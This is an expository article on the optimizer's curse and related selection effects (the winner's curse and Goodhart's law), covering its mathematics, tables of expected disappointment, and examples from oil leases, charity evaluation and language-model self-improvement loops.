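# The optimizer's curse and the selection of plans for favorable model error

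## What the optimizer's curse is

The optimizer's curse is the tendency of the best-looking option to turn out worse than its estimate. It affects any procedure that estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. The name comes from decision analysis, the practice of advising companies and governments on large choices by calculating the expected value of each alternative. The same effect occurs when a family compares houses or a computer program searches for a plan.

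*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) introduces the curse with the example of an executive whose analysts recommend an innovative investment with a large positive expected value. The analysis looks careful and fair, but similar recommendations have somewhat disappointed her before, and she wonders how far to trust this one. Smith and Winkler think her doubt is reasonable even if the analysts are honest, competent and no more likely to guess high than low, because picking the highest estimate is enough to produce the disappointment.

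A plan is anything the decision maker could carry out. Its estimated value is what the analysis predicts it will achieve, and its realized value, or true value, is what it would achieve on average. The definition uses an average because even a well-judged drilling program can hit a dry hole, and such luck evens out over many decisions. Smith and Winkler think of the true value as the answer the analysts would reach with unlimited time, money and computing power. In practice, a $50,000 consulting study might be done in place of a full analysis that would cost millions.

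The estimation error is the estimated value minus the true value, and σ (sigma) is its standard deviation, a measure of its typical size. An estimate is unbiased if, without selection, its error averages zero over many repetitions of the same study. The overstatement is the chosen plan's estimated value minus its realized value. Decision analysts call its average the expected disappointment.

### Three plans of equal worth

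Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three plans, each with a true value of 0. Analysts who don't know this estimate each plan separately, and each estimate is 0 plus a random error from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The decision maker picks the plan with the highest estimate.

The highest of the three estimates is below zero only if all three errors are negative, which happens one time in eight. Otherwise, the decision maker picks a plan with a positive estimate and gets 0. The top estimate is 0.85 on average, so the expected disappointment is also 0.85.

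That number follows from the average distance between two errors. For any three numbers, the distance from the lowest to the highest is half the sum of the three pairwise distances. Two independent errors of this kind differ by 2/√π, or about 1.13, on average. The lowest and highest estimates therefore differ by about 1.69 on average, and by symmetry the highest is on average half that distance, or about 0.85, above zero.

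For any three equally good plans with independent, bell-shaped errors of the same size, the expected disappointment is 85% of the errors' standard deviation, whatever the units or the plans' true value. Suppose three factory sites are each worth $40 million, and the estimates have a standard deviation of $10 million. The highest estimate will average $48.5 million, even though nobody has done anything wrong. With more than three sites, that average would be higher.

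### Why unbiased estimates still disappoint

The general result doesn't need equal plans or bell curves. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a proof that takes two inequalities. Write V for an estimated value and μ for a true value. Let c be the chosen plan, the one with the highest estimate, and let b be the plan that is truly best. They may or may not be the same plan. Then

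V_c − μ_c ≥ V_c − μ_b ≥ V_b − μ_b

The first step holds because μ_b is at least as large as μ_c, so subtracting μ_b gives a result no larger than subtracting μ_c. The second holds because V_c is the highest estimate and so is at least as large as V_b. The facts determine which plan is b before any estimates are made, so b is not chosen for its estimate, and its error averages zero over many repetitions of the analysis. The overstatement on the left is never smaller than that error, so its average is at least zero.

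Rearranging the same quantities shows where the overstatement comes from:

V_c − μ_c = (V_c − V_b) + (μ_b − μ_c) + (V_b − μ_b)

The last bracket averages to zero. The first is the margin by which the chosen plan's estimate exceeded the estimate for b, the best plan, and the second is the true value the decision maker lost by not choosing b. Neither can be negative. So the expected disappointment is positive if there is any chance that errors give another plan a higher estimate than b, and zero otherwise.

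The proof also does not assume that the errors are independent, though dependence changes the size of the effect. Smith and Winkler point out that estimates for competing plans often share an input. For example, estimates for several ways of developing one oil field all rely on the same guess about how much oil is there. In their illustration, two plans are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the decision maker then picks a plan with a high estimate. If the errors always match, the overstatement averages zero, because both estimates are equally likely to be too high or too low and choosing between them does not change the error.

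### Biased estimates and bad choices are different problems

The result does not imply that the analysts' estimates were biased or that the decision maker chose badly.

An estimating method is biased or unbiased before anyone chooses a plan. In the three-plan example every estimate is unbiased, and the top one is still 0.85 too high. If the analysts also added 1 to every estimate out of enthusiasm, the overstatement would be 1.85, and the two causes would be hard to tell apart for anyone who saw only the chosen plans. *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition* (Rasmusen, 1992) cites a 1987 survey of financial officers at Fortune 500 firms in which 80% thought that the revenue forecasts in investment proposals were overstated. Of those, 37% thought the overstatement was intentional and 36% blamed inexperience. They may have been right, since people who propose projects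 have reasons to exaggerate. But selection alone would produce some of the same pattern, and Rasmusen imagines a boss who correctly learns to discount forecasts while wrongly believing that "My staff get emotionally attached to the projects they research." To separate the two causes, the boss would need to know how the rejected projects would have turned out, and companies rarely find that out.

With three equal plans, a bad choice is impossible because no plan is truly better than another, yet this is where the overstatement is largest. Smith and Winkler also worked through the case where the three true values are a fixed gap apart and the error is still 1. Their original article printed the wrong disappointment figures for this case because of a mistake in the simulation, and Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected them. At a gap of 1, for example, the article gave 0.22 and the right figure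 is 0.54. Ben-Haim's notes still reproduce the old figures. In the table below, the second column gives the corrected disappointment and the third gives the chance of a correct choice. The last column gives the average true value lost by not picking the best plan, which comes from a numerical integration of the same setup.

| Gap between neighboring true values | Expected disappointment | Chance of picking the best plan | Average true value lost |
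| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 0.98 | 0.05 |

(At a gap of 0 the one-in-three chance is harmless, since all the plans are equally good.)

As the gap between the plans' true values widens, the overstatement of the chosen plan's value falls steadily, but the loss from wrong choices first rises and then falls. Choosing the wrong plan loses nothing when the plans are equally good, and it rarely happens when one is much better. The loss is largest in between, where the plans differ enough to matter but not enough for the analysis to rank them reliably.

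Even there, a decision maker who has only these estimates to go on can't do better by picking the second-ranked plan. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a charity evaluator ranking 30 programs. The programs' true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars, and the errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50. Over ten thousand runs, the top program's estimate was typically about 50 lives too high, an overestimate of roughly 25%. But the top-ranked program was the best one in a narrow majority of runs, and in most of the others the best program ranked second or third. The evaluator should therefore still fund the top program, but expect it to save fewer lives than estimated.

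This depends on every estimate being about equally noisy. The same simulation showed that when some plans have much larger errors than others, the plan with the highest estimate can be a poor choice.

### From oil leases to decision trees

The idea first drew attention in the oil business. In 1971 three engineers at Atlantic Richfield, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, tried to explain why companies that had bought drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico were earning so little. They reckoned that, leaving out the years before 1950, when land was cheap, the Gulf had paid less than the local credit union. The companies bought their leases in sealed-bid auctions. Each had its own experts estimate how much oil lay under a tract, and the company with the most optimistic experts tended to win. This became known as the winner's curse. Oren and Williams (1975), in *On Competitive Bidding*, built a formal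 model to test the argument and found that it held much more generally than Capen, Clapp and Campbell had proposed.

*The Winner's Curse* (Thaler 1988) reviews studies of how the leases turned out. One study followed 1,223 leases issued between 1954 and 1969 and found an average loss of $192,128 per lease in present value, with 62% of the leases dry. A second study, using a lower discount rate and different assumptions about oil prices, concluded that the companies had made money overall. But it also found that 12 of the 18 biggest bidders would have earned more by scaling down all their bids, and that the median bidder would have done best by bidding about two-thirds as much. The evidence that many companies overbid is therefore stronger than the evidence that they lost money, which depends on the discount rate and assumed oil prices.

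Experiments show the effect more cleanly. Thaler describes 48 auctions in which Boston University business students bid on jars of coins and other objects, each worth $8. The students' average guess was $5.13, almost $3 too low, but the average winning bid was $10.01, about $2 more than the objects were worth.

The winner's curse and the optimizer's curse involve the same mathematics but differ in how the selection happens. In an auction, many bidders estimate the value of one prize, and competition selects the bidder whose estimate has the largest upward error. In the optimizer's curse, a single planner estimates the values of many options and chooses among them.

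The optimizer's curse and the winner's curse also differ in their consequences. Thaler distinguishes a severe version of the winner's curse, in which the winner pays more than the prize is worth, from a mild one, in which the prize is worth less than the winner estimated. The mild version is the same as overstatement. The severe version requires a price that depends on the estimate, which a planner choosing among options with fixed costs doesn't face. Such a planner can lower its expectations and keep the same plan, but a bidder who sees the problem has to lower the bid, and will then win fewer auctions, especially against rivals who haven't noticed it.

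Versions without an auction soon followed. In 1974 Brown pointed out that when a company adopts a few of the many investment projects it considers, those few tend to earn less than projected, even if the projections are right on average for the whole set. Harrison and March described the general case in 1984 and called the gap between outcome and expectation "postdecision surprise." Thaler's example is a university department hiring an assistant professor. The more candidates it interviews, the better its hire will be, but the more likely that person is to fall short of expectations.

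In a 2006 paper, Smith and Winkler named the effect for decision analysis, argued that the field had not properly understood it, and proposed a Bayesian correction that pulls each estimate toward what one would have believed before the analysis. The statistician Andrew Gelman had been working independently on the same problem with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu, and they published "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees" in 2007. Gelman writes in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that their paper has had three citations in nearly twenty years and that he thinks Smith and Winkler's is better.

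Smith and Winkler consider one choice among many options, while Gelman and his colleagues consider many small choices between two options each, arranged in a tree. Chance determines which of many situations the decision maker is in, and in each situation the decision maker takes the option with the higher estimate. The obvious way to value the whole tree is to average the estimates of the chosen options over all the situations. The errors don't cancel in that average, because each choice favors estimates that err upward, and adding more situations of the same kind leaves the average just as inflated.

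## How the overstatement grows with the number of plans compared

Adding options to a single choice, by contrast, inflates the top estimate further. In Smith and Winkler's figures for equally good plans, which Ben-Haim reprints, the expected disappointment is 0.56 error standard deviations with two plans, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a web page about the largest of many bell-curve draws, lists exact values, which reach 2.51 with a hundred plans. For the company choosing among $40 million factory sites, the highest estimate would average about $55 million with ten sites and $65 million with a hundred.

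All these figures are values of one function, m(N), which is the average value of the largest of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When N plans are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the overstatement is σ·m(N). Searching through more of these plans doesn't find a better one, because they are all equally good.

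### When the plans differ in quality

Suppose that the true values of the candidate plans follow a bell curve with mean 0 and spread τ, and that each estimate adds an independent error of typical size σ. Variances of independent quantities add, so the estimates follow a wider bell curve with standard deviation √(τ²+σ²). The highest of N estimates therefore averages

√(τ²+σ²) · m(N)

Part of that height is real quality and part is error. Let r be the reliability, τ²/(τ²+σ²), which is the share of the variation in estimates that reflects real differences. For each plan, with true value μ and estimate V, consider the leftover μ − rV. Its covariance with V is τ² − r(τ²+σ²), which is zero. For bell-shaped quantities like these, zero covariance means independence, so picking the plan with the highest V has no effect on the leftover, which still averages zero. The true value of the chosen plan is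 then r times its estimate on average:

realized value = τ²/√(τ²+σ²) · m(N)

overstatement = σ²/√(τ²+σ²) · m(N)

Animal and plant breeders use the same relation to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage will show up in the offspring.

The table gives the results when real differences and errors are equally large (τ = σ = 1).

| Plans compared (N) | m(N) | Estimated value of the chosen plan | Realized value | Overstatement |
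| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 3.44 |

Going from ten plans to a million more than triples the disappointment, but it also more than triples the value of the chosen plan. Stopping at ten plans to limit the disappointment would give up about two-thirds of the value available from comparing a million. These figures hold when every estimate is equally noisy and the errors are bell-shaped. If some estimates are much noisier than others, or the errors are heavy-tailed, comparing more plans can lead to choosing a worse one.

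The overstatement also grows with the size of the errors. In titotal's model of 30 charity programs, errors of 50 lives give a top estimate of about 228 lives and a realized value of about 183. Errors of 200 lives double the top estimate to about 457 and halve the realized value to about 91.

Because m(N) appears in both formulas, it cancels out of their ratio. The chosen plan's realized value is therefore the same fraction of its estimate, r, however many plans the planner compared, as long as both are measured from the average plan. But a deduction applied equally to every estimate would have to grow with the number of plans. With errors of 200 lives, evaluators would need to subtract about 365 lives from every program's estimate to offset the curse among 30 programs, and about 580 lives among 1,000.

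Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested these formulas on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model writes four new versions, scores them on a small set of questions, and keeps the best one if it beats the current version. Hu and Tang picked the best version using 8 to 256 questions from a 600-question set, then measured its lead over the average of that round's versions on the remaining questions. Across these question counts and nine experimental settings, the reliability formula predicted the ratio of real lead to apparent lead with an average error of 0.064. It overestimated the ratio when a few rewrites were extremely bad, because the true values then don't follow a bell curve. With 16 questions, the winner's real lead was between 1% and 51% of its apparent lead.

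They also compared the model with the gains reported in the first round of complete runs. With 16 questions, the reported gains were too high by 9.1 points on average, and the model predicted an overstatement of 9.0. With 64 questions, they were too high by 3.2 points, and the model predicted 3.8. The predictions were close on average, but in individual settings they missed by as much as six points.

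A single new plan can be overstated too, even though m(1) is zero, if the planner adopts it only when it looks better than the status quo. That rule selects for favorable error, whereas carrying out the plan whatever its estimate does not. Hu and Tang give the example of a change that is truly worse than the current version by one standard deviation of the estimate's error. The estimate is unbiased, but when the change looks good enough to adopt, the error averages 1.53 standard deviations.

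### Why the growth is slow

A bell curve's tail falls extremely fast. The chance that a single draw exceeds a height x shrinks roughly as e^(−x²/2). Among N draws, the largest typically lands near the height that one draw in N would exceed, so e^(−x²/2) is roughly 1/N, and solving for x gives √(2 ln N). Multiplying the number of plans by ten adds 0.97 to m(N) when N goes from 10 to 100, and 0.73 when it goes from 100 to 1,000. To double the benefit of comparing ten plans, a planner would have to compare nearly 600. Doubling it again would take more than a billion. (At that point, effort spent on making the estimates more accurate may be worth far more.)

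The formula √(2 ln N) has the right pattern of growth but is too large. It leaves out a factor of about 1/(2.5x) in the probability that a draw exceeds x, and that factor is already 1/10 at x = 4. For four plans it gives 1.67, as Hu and Tang point out, when the true figure is 1.03. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, compared it with exact values for much larger N and urged people to stop using it unless N is "fantastically large." They recommend instead the height that a single draw exceeds with probability 0.56/N (the 0.56 is e^(−γ), where γ is Euler's constant).

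| N | Exact m(N) | √(2 ln N) | DasGupta and colleagues' approximation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.80 | 2.28 |
| 500 | 3.04 | 3.53 | 3.06 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 | 3.86 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 | 4.87 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 6.09 | 6.44 | 6.09 |

Still, √(2 ln N) is useful as an upper bound, which *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) proves in one line. The overstatement of the chosen plan is that plan's error, which can't be larger than the largest error among all N plans, and the largest error averages at most σ√(2 ln N). The plans' true values don't enter the proof, so the bound holds however they differ. The proof requires only that the errors average zero and have tails no heavier than a bell curve's. The errors don't need to be independent, since the bound on the largest draw also holds for dependent draws (Nobel, *Gaussian Extreme Values*, 2023).

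*Harness Evolution* used the ceiling to decide which of its results to trust. The paper tested changes to the software that surrounds a language model, and a single run of its 48-task test had a standard deviation of 0.023. Picking the best of 10 to 30 versions could then inflate the score by as much as 0.05 or 0.06. The paper remeasured three results with more runs before reporting them.

A similar bound applies to the loss from choosing the wrong plan. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies planners that search inside a world model, a learned simulator that predicts the results of a sequence of actions. It shows that the chosen plan falls short of the best candidate by at most 2σ√(2 ln N) on average. The proof assumes that the set of candidates is fixed and that their true values are unrelated to the errors. Many AI planners don't use a fixed set, because they use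 early estimates to decide which plans to try next. For these planners, Jia and colleagues treat the bound as a prediction to test, not as a guarantee.

### Real gaps between the best plans

For given errors, real differences between plans reduce the overstatement. In the bell-curve formula they multiply it by σ/√(τ²+σ²), which is 0.71 when τ = σ. Smith and Winkler's example of three plans a fixed gap apart shows the same thing without assuming that true values follow a bell curve. More rows from the correction that Smith and Winkler published show how much the mistake in their article matters:

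| Gap between neighboring true values | Expected disappointment as first published | Corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| 1.2 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| 1.6 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 2.6 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

In the original figures, the disappointment falls to 0.10 when the gap between options is 1.6 error standard deviations, but the correct gap is 2.6. Someone relying on the published article would wrongly conclude that modest differences between options make the curse negligible.

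When plans differ in true value, the overstatement depends on how many are close enough to the best for an error to put them on top. Suppose three plans are equally good and 97 others are worse by five error standard deviations. The planner almost never chooses one of the 97, so the overstatement is about 0.85 error standard deviations, the figure for three plans, rather than 2.51, the figure for a hundred.

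When true values follow a bell curve, further search keeps finding plans close to the best one. The best of 30 draws is on average only 0.43 standard deviations ahead of the second best, and this lead shrinks as N grows. The Cauchy distribution, a standard example of extremely uneven values, has a typical best-of-30 value of about 14 by DasGupta and colleagues' formula, against about 2 for the bell curve. With values this uneven, one plan is usually far ahead of the others, and ordinary errors can't change which plan ranks first.

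Titotal expected a long tail of true values to weaken the curse for this reason, and simulations of the charity model support the prediction. As the tail of the true effects gets longer, the overestimate shrinks, until in the most extreme cases the top program's estimate is about right. Skewing the true effects to the right without lengthening the tail makes little difference. The curse is therefore weaker for a planner whose options include a few outstanding plans than for one choosing among many similar plans, provided the planner's errors stay moderate, since a long tail of errors strengthens the curse.

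### Errors that every plan shares

When each estimate contains an error shared by every plan and a separate error of its own, the shared error doesn't affect which plan the planner picks, and it averages zero. So the σ in the formulas should be the typical size of the separate errors only.

With equally good plans, the overstatement falls to 71% of σ·m(N) when the correlation between any two errors is 0.5, and to 32% when it is 0.9. If the plans differ in quality, correlated errors also lead to a better choice. With τ = σ = 1 and a hundred plans, making half of the error variance common to all plans cuts the overstatement from 1.77 to 1.02 and raises the realized value from 1.77 to 2.05.

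Charity programs can share errors too. For instance, a wrong figure for malaria in Uganda affects the estimates for both a vaccine program and a bed-net program there. A simple way to model this is to make each program's error a weighted average of a global error shared by all programs and an error of its own. With errors of 200 and no global part, the top program saves about 91 lives per million dollars. With equal weights it saves about 144, and the overestimate falls from 365 to 144. If the error is entirely global, the ranking is perfect and the top program saves about 204. Titotal warns that correcting for the curse as if all errors were independent corrects too much.

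Shared errors are harmless only on average. In the all-global case, the estimate for the chosen program is still typically off by 200 lives in either direction. These errors cancel only over many analyses, each with a fresh shared error, so a planner that uses the same flawed model for every decision will repeat the same error each time.

In Hu and Tang's experiments, the rewrites shared error because they were all scored against the same current version on the same questions. About half of the error variance was shared (the separate part was 44% to 60%). Reducing each winner's lead according to its reliability removed most of the average overstatement, but in individual settings the reported gain was still off by −8.5 to +5.8 points. Comparing the rewrites with each other can't reveal that remaining error, because it is the same for all of them.

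Shared true values have the opposite effect to shared errors. If the plans are about equally good, for instance because they all depend on the same market, but their errors are separate, then τ is small. As τ shrinks, the overstatement rises toward σ·m(N) and the benefit of search falls toward zero.

### Near-duplicate plans

A planner may also generate many near-copies of the same plan, which have nearly the same true value and nearly the same error. A hundred plans made up of ten families of ten near-copies behave like ten plans, so m(N) is 1.54 instead of 2.51. Near-copies reduce both the overstatement and the benefit of the search, whereas a shared error alone reduces only the overstatement.

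Finance researchers have worked on this problem because they often test thousands of versions of a trading strategy on the same historical prices. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) simulates 500 strategies with no real skill and measures how much the winner's record is inflated. The median inflation by this measure is 0.62 when the strategies are near-copies (effectively about 1 independent strategy) and 3.23 when they are independent (effectively 500).

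There are several ways to count independent plans. *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) groups 2,304 tested versions into 9 independent clusters. If all 2,304 versions were independent and worthless, the estimate for the best one would be about 3.5 standard deviations too high on average, compared with 1.5 for 9 versions. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) estimates the effective number from how strongly the tested settings correlate with each other. Both methods involve judgment, but m(N) grows so slowly that a rough count is often enough. If the true number were 18 instead of 9, the average overstatement would rise only from 1.5 to 1.8 standard deviations.

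A common formula for the effective number of correlated samples badly underestimates the overstatement. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) applies it to language models that answer the same question many times, and gives the effective number as n/[1+(n−1)ρ], where ρ is the correlation between samples. With ρ = 0.5, the result never exceeds 2, however many samples the model produces. This is correct for the precision of an average, which is what the paper uses it for. But the largest of many correlated estimates keeps rising as more are added, because the independent part of each error can produce a new extreme. For 1,000 equally good plans whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, the overstatement is 2.29σ, the same as for about 56 independent plans. A planner that used an effective number of 2 would expect 0.56σ, about a quarter of the real figure.

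### Choosing several plans instead of one

Spreading resources over the top few plans reduces the overestimate only modestly, because the second and third estimates are also high partly through luck. In the charity model with errors of 200, the top program's estimate is about 365 lives too high. Splitting the money equally among the top three lowers the average overestimate to about 300, but it also reduces the lives saved per million dollars from about 91 to about 75. In simulations with larger portfolios, the overestimate also shrinks and the result worsens each time the money is spread more thinly.

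Splitting the money can help when one program's estimate is far less certain than the rest and nobody knows which one, since that program will often have the highest estimate by luck. A charity may also run out of useful ways to spend more money, which is a good reason to fund several regardless of the errors.

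## When more search selects a worse plan

The bell-curve table is for estimates that are equally noisy and have bell-shaped errors. When either condition fails, a long search can select a worse plan than a short one, and sometimes a worse plan than a random draw.

### Options with unequal uncertainty

*Goodhart's Curse*, an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky in the online encyclopedia Arbital, gives an example with ten options whose estimated values are all unbiased. Five options are worth 10 each, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 2. The other five are worth −20 each, and their errors have a standard deviation of 100.

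The highest estimate among the five good options averages about 12.3. A bad option has a higher estimate than that if its error is above about 32, which is a third of its standard deviation and happens 37% of the time. The chance that all five bad options fall short is 0.627⁵, or about 10%, so choosing the highest estimate selects a bad option about nine times in ten. The winning estimate averages about 99, but the true value of the chosen option averages about −17, compared with −5 for a random pick.

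The result depends on how many options there are. The table keeps Yudkowsky's values and errors and varies the number of options.

| Good options | Bad options | Chance of choosing a bad one | Average realized value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 38% | −1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 61% | −8.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 90% | −17.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 99% | −19.7 |

Picking the option with the highest estimate beats a random pick when there is one option of each kind, but does worse than random when there are two of each. Good options have small errors, so adding more of them barely raises the highest estimate among them, while each extra bad option adds another chance of an error of 50 or 100.

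The organization theorist James March found the same pattern among competing firms in 1991, in a model that Liu and Tsay (2023) review in *A normative theory of luck*. Each firm's performance is drawn from a bell curve with its own mean and variance. As the number of competitors grows, the means matter less, and the top performer is likely to be the firm with the highest variance. A wide bell curve falls off more slowly than a narrow one, so the widest curve produces nearly all the most extreme results. A weak firm that wants to finish first therefore has a reason to take more risk.

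### When a high score points to a noisy estimate

A chooser who knows which estimates are noisy can discount them. Often nobody knows, but the size of an estimate is a clue to how noisy it is. In Yudkowsky's example, an estimate of 12 comes from a good option 97% of the time, but an estimate of 18 does so only 2% of the time, because a good option would need an error of four standard deviations to reach 18. Someone who knew the makeup of the ten options, but not which was which, should prefer an option estimated at 12 to one estimated at 90.

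Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu made this point about people and firms in their 2012 paper "Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability." Oikofuge's blog post *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes their two models. In one, agents of varying skill go through a series of trials, and each success makes the next one more likely. When this feedback is strong, the agents with the most successes have less skill on average than those with somewhat fewer. Very skilled agents are rare and luck can't add much to their already high scores, so the top places go to the lucky ones among the many moderately skilled agents. The other model uses random noise instead of feedback and gives a similar result. The effect depends on whether skill alone could produce the extreme score or luck is also needed.

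Liu and Tsay illustrate the idea with an analysis of 8,297 acts on the US Billboard chart from 1980 to 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 averaged, at best, a position between 40 and 45 with their next single. Acts that peaked between 22 and 30 had the best predicted next position. This pattern fits the model, although novelty hits could produce it without any feedback.

The Oikofuge post also covers earnings data on 49,000 Swedish men who took a cognitive test during military service. Average scores rise with pay up to about 600,000 kronor (about €60,000) a year, then level off, with a slight dip among the very highest earners. Because the plateau is clearer than the dip, the data better support the claim that extreme success is weak evidence about ability than the claim that it signals lower ability.

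### Rare, very large errors

Unequal uncertainty does the most harm when the noisy estimates are rare, because then nobody thinks to look for them. Suppose a planner's estimates are usually decent, but one in a thousand is a blunder, such as a misplaced decimal point or a case the model wasn't built to handle. The true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ = 1. Ordinary errors also have a standard deviation of 1, while blunders have a standard deviation of 100.

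About half of all blunders err upward, and almost all of those beat every ordinary estimate, since the best ordinary estimate is only 2 to 6 and blunders are typically off by 100. Each plan therefore has a chance of roughly 0.00048 of being a blunder that beats the ordinary plans. The chance that a set of N plans contains none of these is about e^(−0.00048N). When it contains none, the planner picks the best-looking ordinary plan, which is worth m(N)/√2 on average by the bell-curve formula. When it contains one or more, the planner picks a blunder, whose high estimate is almost entirely error, and gets a plan of roughly average quality. Average plans are worth 0 here, so

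realized value ≈ e^(−0.00048N) · m(N)/√2

For a thousand plans this is 0.62 × 2.29, or 1.42.

| Plans compared (N) | Chance that the chosen plan is a blunder | Average estimate of the chosen plan | Average realized value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.5% | 2.6 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 5% | 7.3 | 1.69 |
| 1,000 | 38% | 37 | 1.42 |
| 10,000 | 99% | 151 | 0.04 |

Realized value peaks at about 1.77, when the planner compares around 250 plans. Beyond that, an additional plan is still more likely to be a real improvement than a winning blunder, but the improvement is usually small and a winning blunder loses nearly all the value of the search, so the expected loss is larger than the expected gain. At 10,000 plans, the planner does hardly better than picking at random, unless it knows the blunder rate well enough to distrust an estimate of 151.

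The standard deviation of the errors, which is 3.3 across all plans, does not reveal this. With σ = 3.3, the bell-curve formula predicts a realized value of 0.72 for a hundred plans and 1.11 for ten thousand. The first figure is far too low and the second far too high, because the blunders account for most of the standard deviation well before the search is large enough for them to determine most choices.

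A modest spot check would not help either. If the planner's owners examined 250 plans at random, they would find no blunder 78% of the time. If blunders were ten times rarer, the peak would move to around 1,700 plans, and even a larger spot check would usually find nothing.

### Goodhart's law and the two kinds of tail

The blunder example uses one particular mix of errors. Work on Goodhart's law gives general conditions under which more search selects a worse plan. The law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually worded "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Arbital's example is IBM, which once paid programmers by the line of code. Lines of code then became a worse guide to productivity.

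*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this happens. In the *regressional* variant, the measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for noise. This is the optimizer's curse with a measure in place of an estimate. In the *extremal* variant, extreme values of the measure occur in unusual conditions, where the usual relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. For instance, wind speed rises predictably with height near the ground but follows a different rule above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.

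How much harm the regressional variant does depends on the tail of the noise, meaning how fast the chance of an error shrinks as the error gets larger. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved two theorems about this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, a paper mainly about whether penalizing a language model for drifting away from the original model during training protects against flaws in the reward. Let V = μ + e, where V is a plan's estimated value, μ its true value and e the error in the estimate. The theorems concern how E[μ | V ≥ t], the average true value of plans whose estimates reach a bar t, changes as t rises.

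**Light tails.** Suppose that μ and e are independent, and that μ has a finite average and no upper limit. If Pr(e > t+1)/Pr(e > t) → 0 as t grows, then

E[μ | V ≥ t] → ∞

In words, if large errors become rare fast enough, raising the bar keeps selecting better plans without limit.

**Heavy tails.** Suppose that μ and e are independent and that μ has a finite average. Suppose also that e is subexponential, which means that when two independent errors have a very large sum, the cause is almost always one huge error and not two fairly large ones. Finally, suppose that the tail of e is heavier than the tail of μ by a wide enough margin (for some p > 1, t^p · Pr(μ > t)/Pr(e > t) → 0). Then

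E[μ | V ≥ t] → E[μ]

In words, the plans that clear a very high bar are no better on average than plans picked at random.

Whether more search selects a worse plan depends on the tail of the error distribution. Suppose one plan is better than another by 1, so it can clear the same threshold with an error smaller by 1. If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, an error above 4 is 110 times as likely as an error above 5, and an error above 9 is about 15,000 times as likely as one above 10, so the better plan's advantage grows as the threshold rises. If instead the chance of an error above x is 1/x², an error above 4 is only 1.56 times as likely as one above 5, and an error above 99 is only 1.02 times as likely as one above 100. At a high threshold, being better then hardly improves a plan's odds of clearing it.

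Exponential errors are the borderline case. With a standard deviation of 1, the ratio is always about 2.7, however high the bar. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works this case out for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average goal rises at first, then stays constant as selection gets stricter, so further search neither helps nor harms.

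The blunder example is light-tailed by these definitions, since it mixes two bell curves. By the first theorem, realized value must eventually recover and grow without limit, but the recovery begins only when estimates become extreme even for blunders. To get back to the 1.69 that a hundred plans gave, the planner would have to compare so many plans that writing the number out would take more than 6,000 digits. In any practical search, the blunders do the same damage as a heavy tail, so a proof that errors are light-tailed gives little assurance if one kind of error is rare and very large.

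### How far selection can go before it backfires

El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an error whose probability density falls off as x^(−3.5), a power law. The error's standard deviation is 1/256 of the goal's, so the measure and the goal have a correlation of about 0.99999. As selection gets stricter, the average goal rises, then falls sharply, and ends at the value it would have with no selection. The fall happens roughly between selecting the top 1 in 256 and selecting the top 1 in a million.

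This model gives a rule of thumb that selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between measure and goal, can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.9, the limit is the top 49%, and with 0.99 it is the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. These limits assume that the goal has a ceiling and the error has a power-law tail, so they don't apply to bell-curve errors. If the goal also follows a power law, the result depends on which tail is thicker. When the goal's tail is thicker, the measure works very well at the top. In one example where the error's tail is thicker, the harm begins only around the top 1 in 4 million.

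Selection can also happen in rounds, as when a planner repeatedly drops its weakest candidates. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection is Worse*, simulated 50 firms, each with high or low skill. A firm's performance is its skill plus luck. In every period the worst 10% leave and new firms replace them. When luck stays with a firm for life and follows a bell curve, the share of high-skill firms rises steadily. When it instead comes from a heavy-tailed distribution, the share rises, then falls back toward the initial 50%, and firms that have survived 100 rounds are less likely to be skilled than those that have survived 20.

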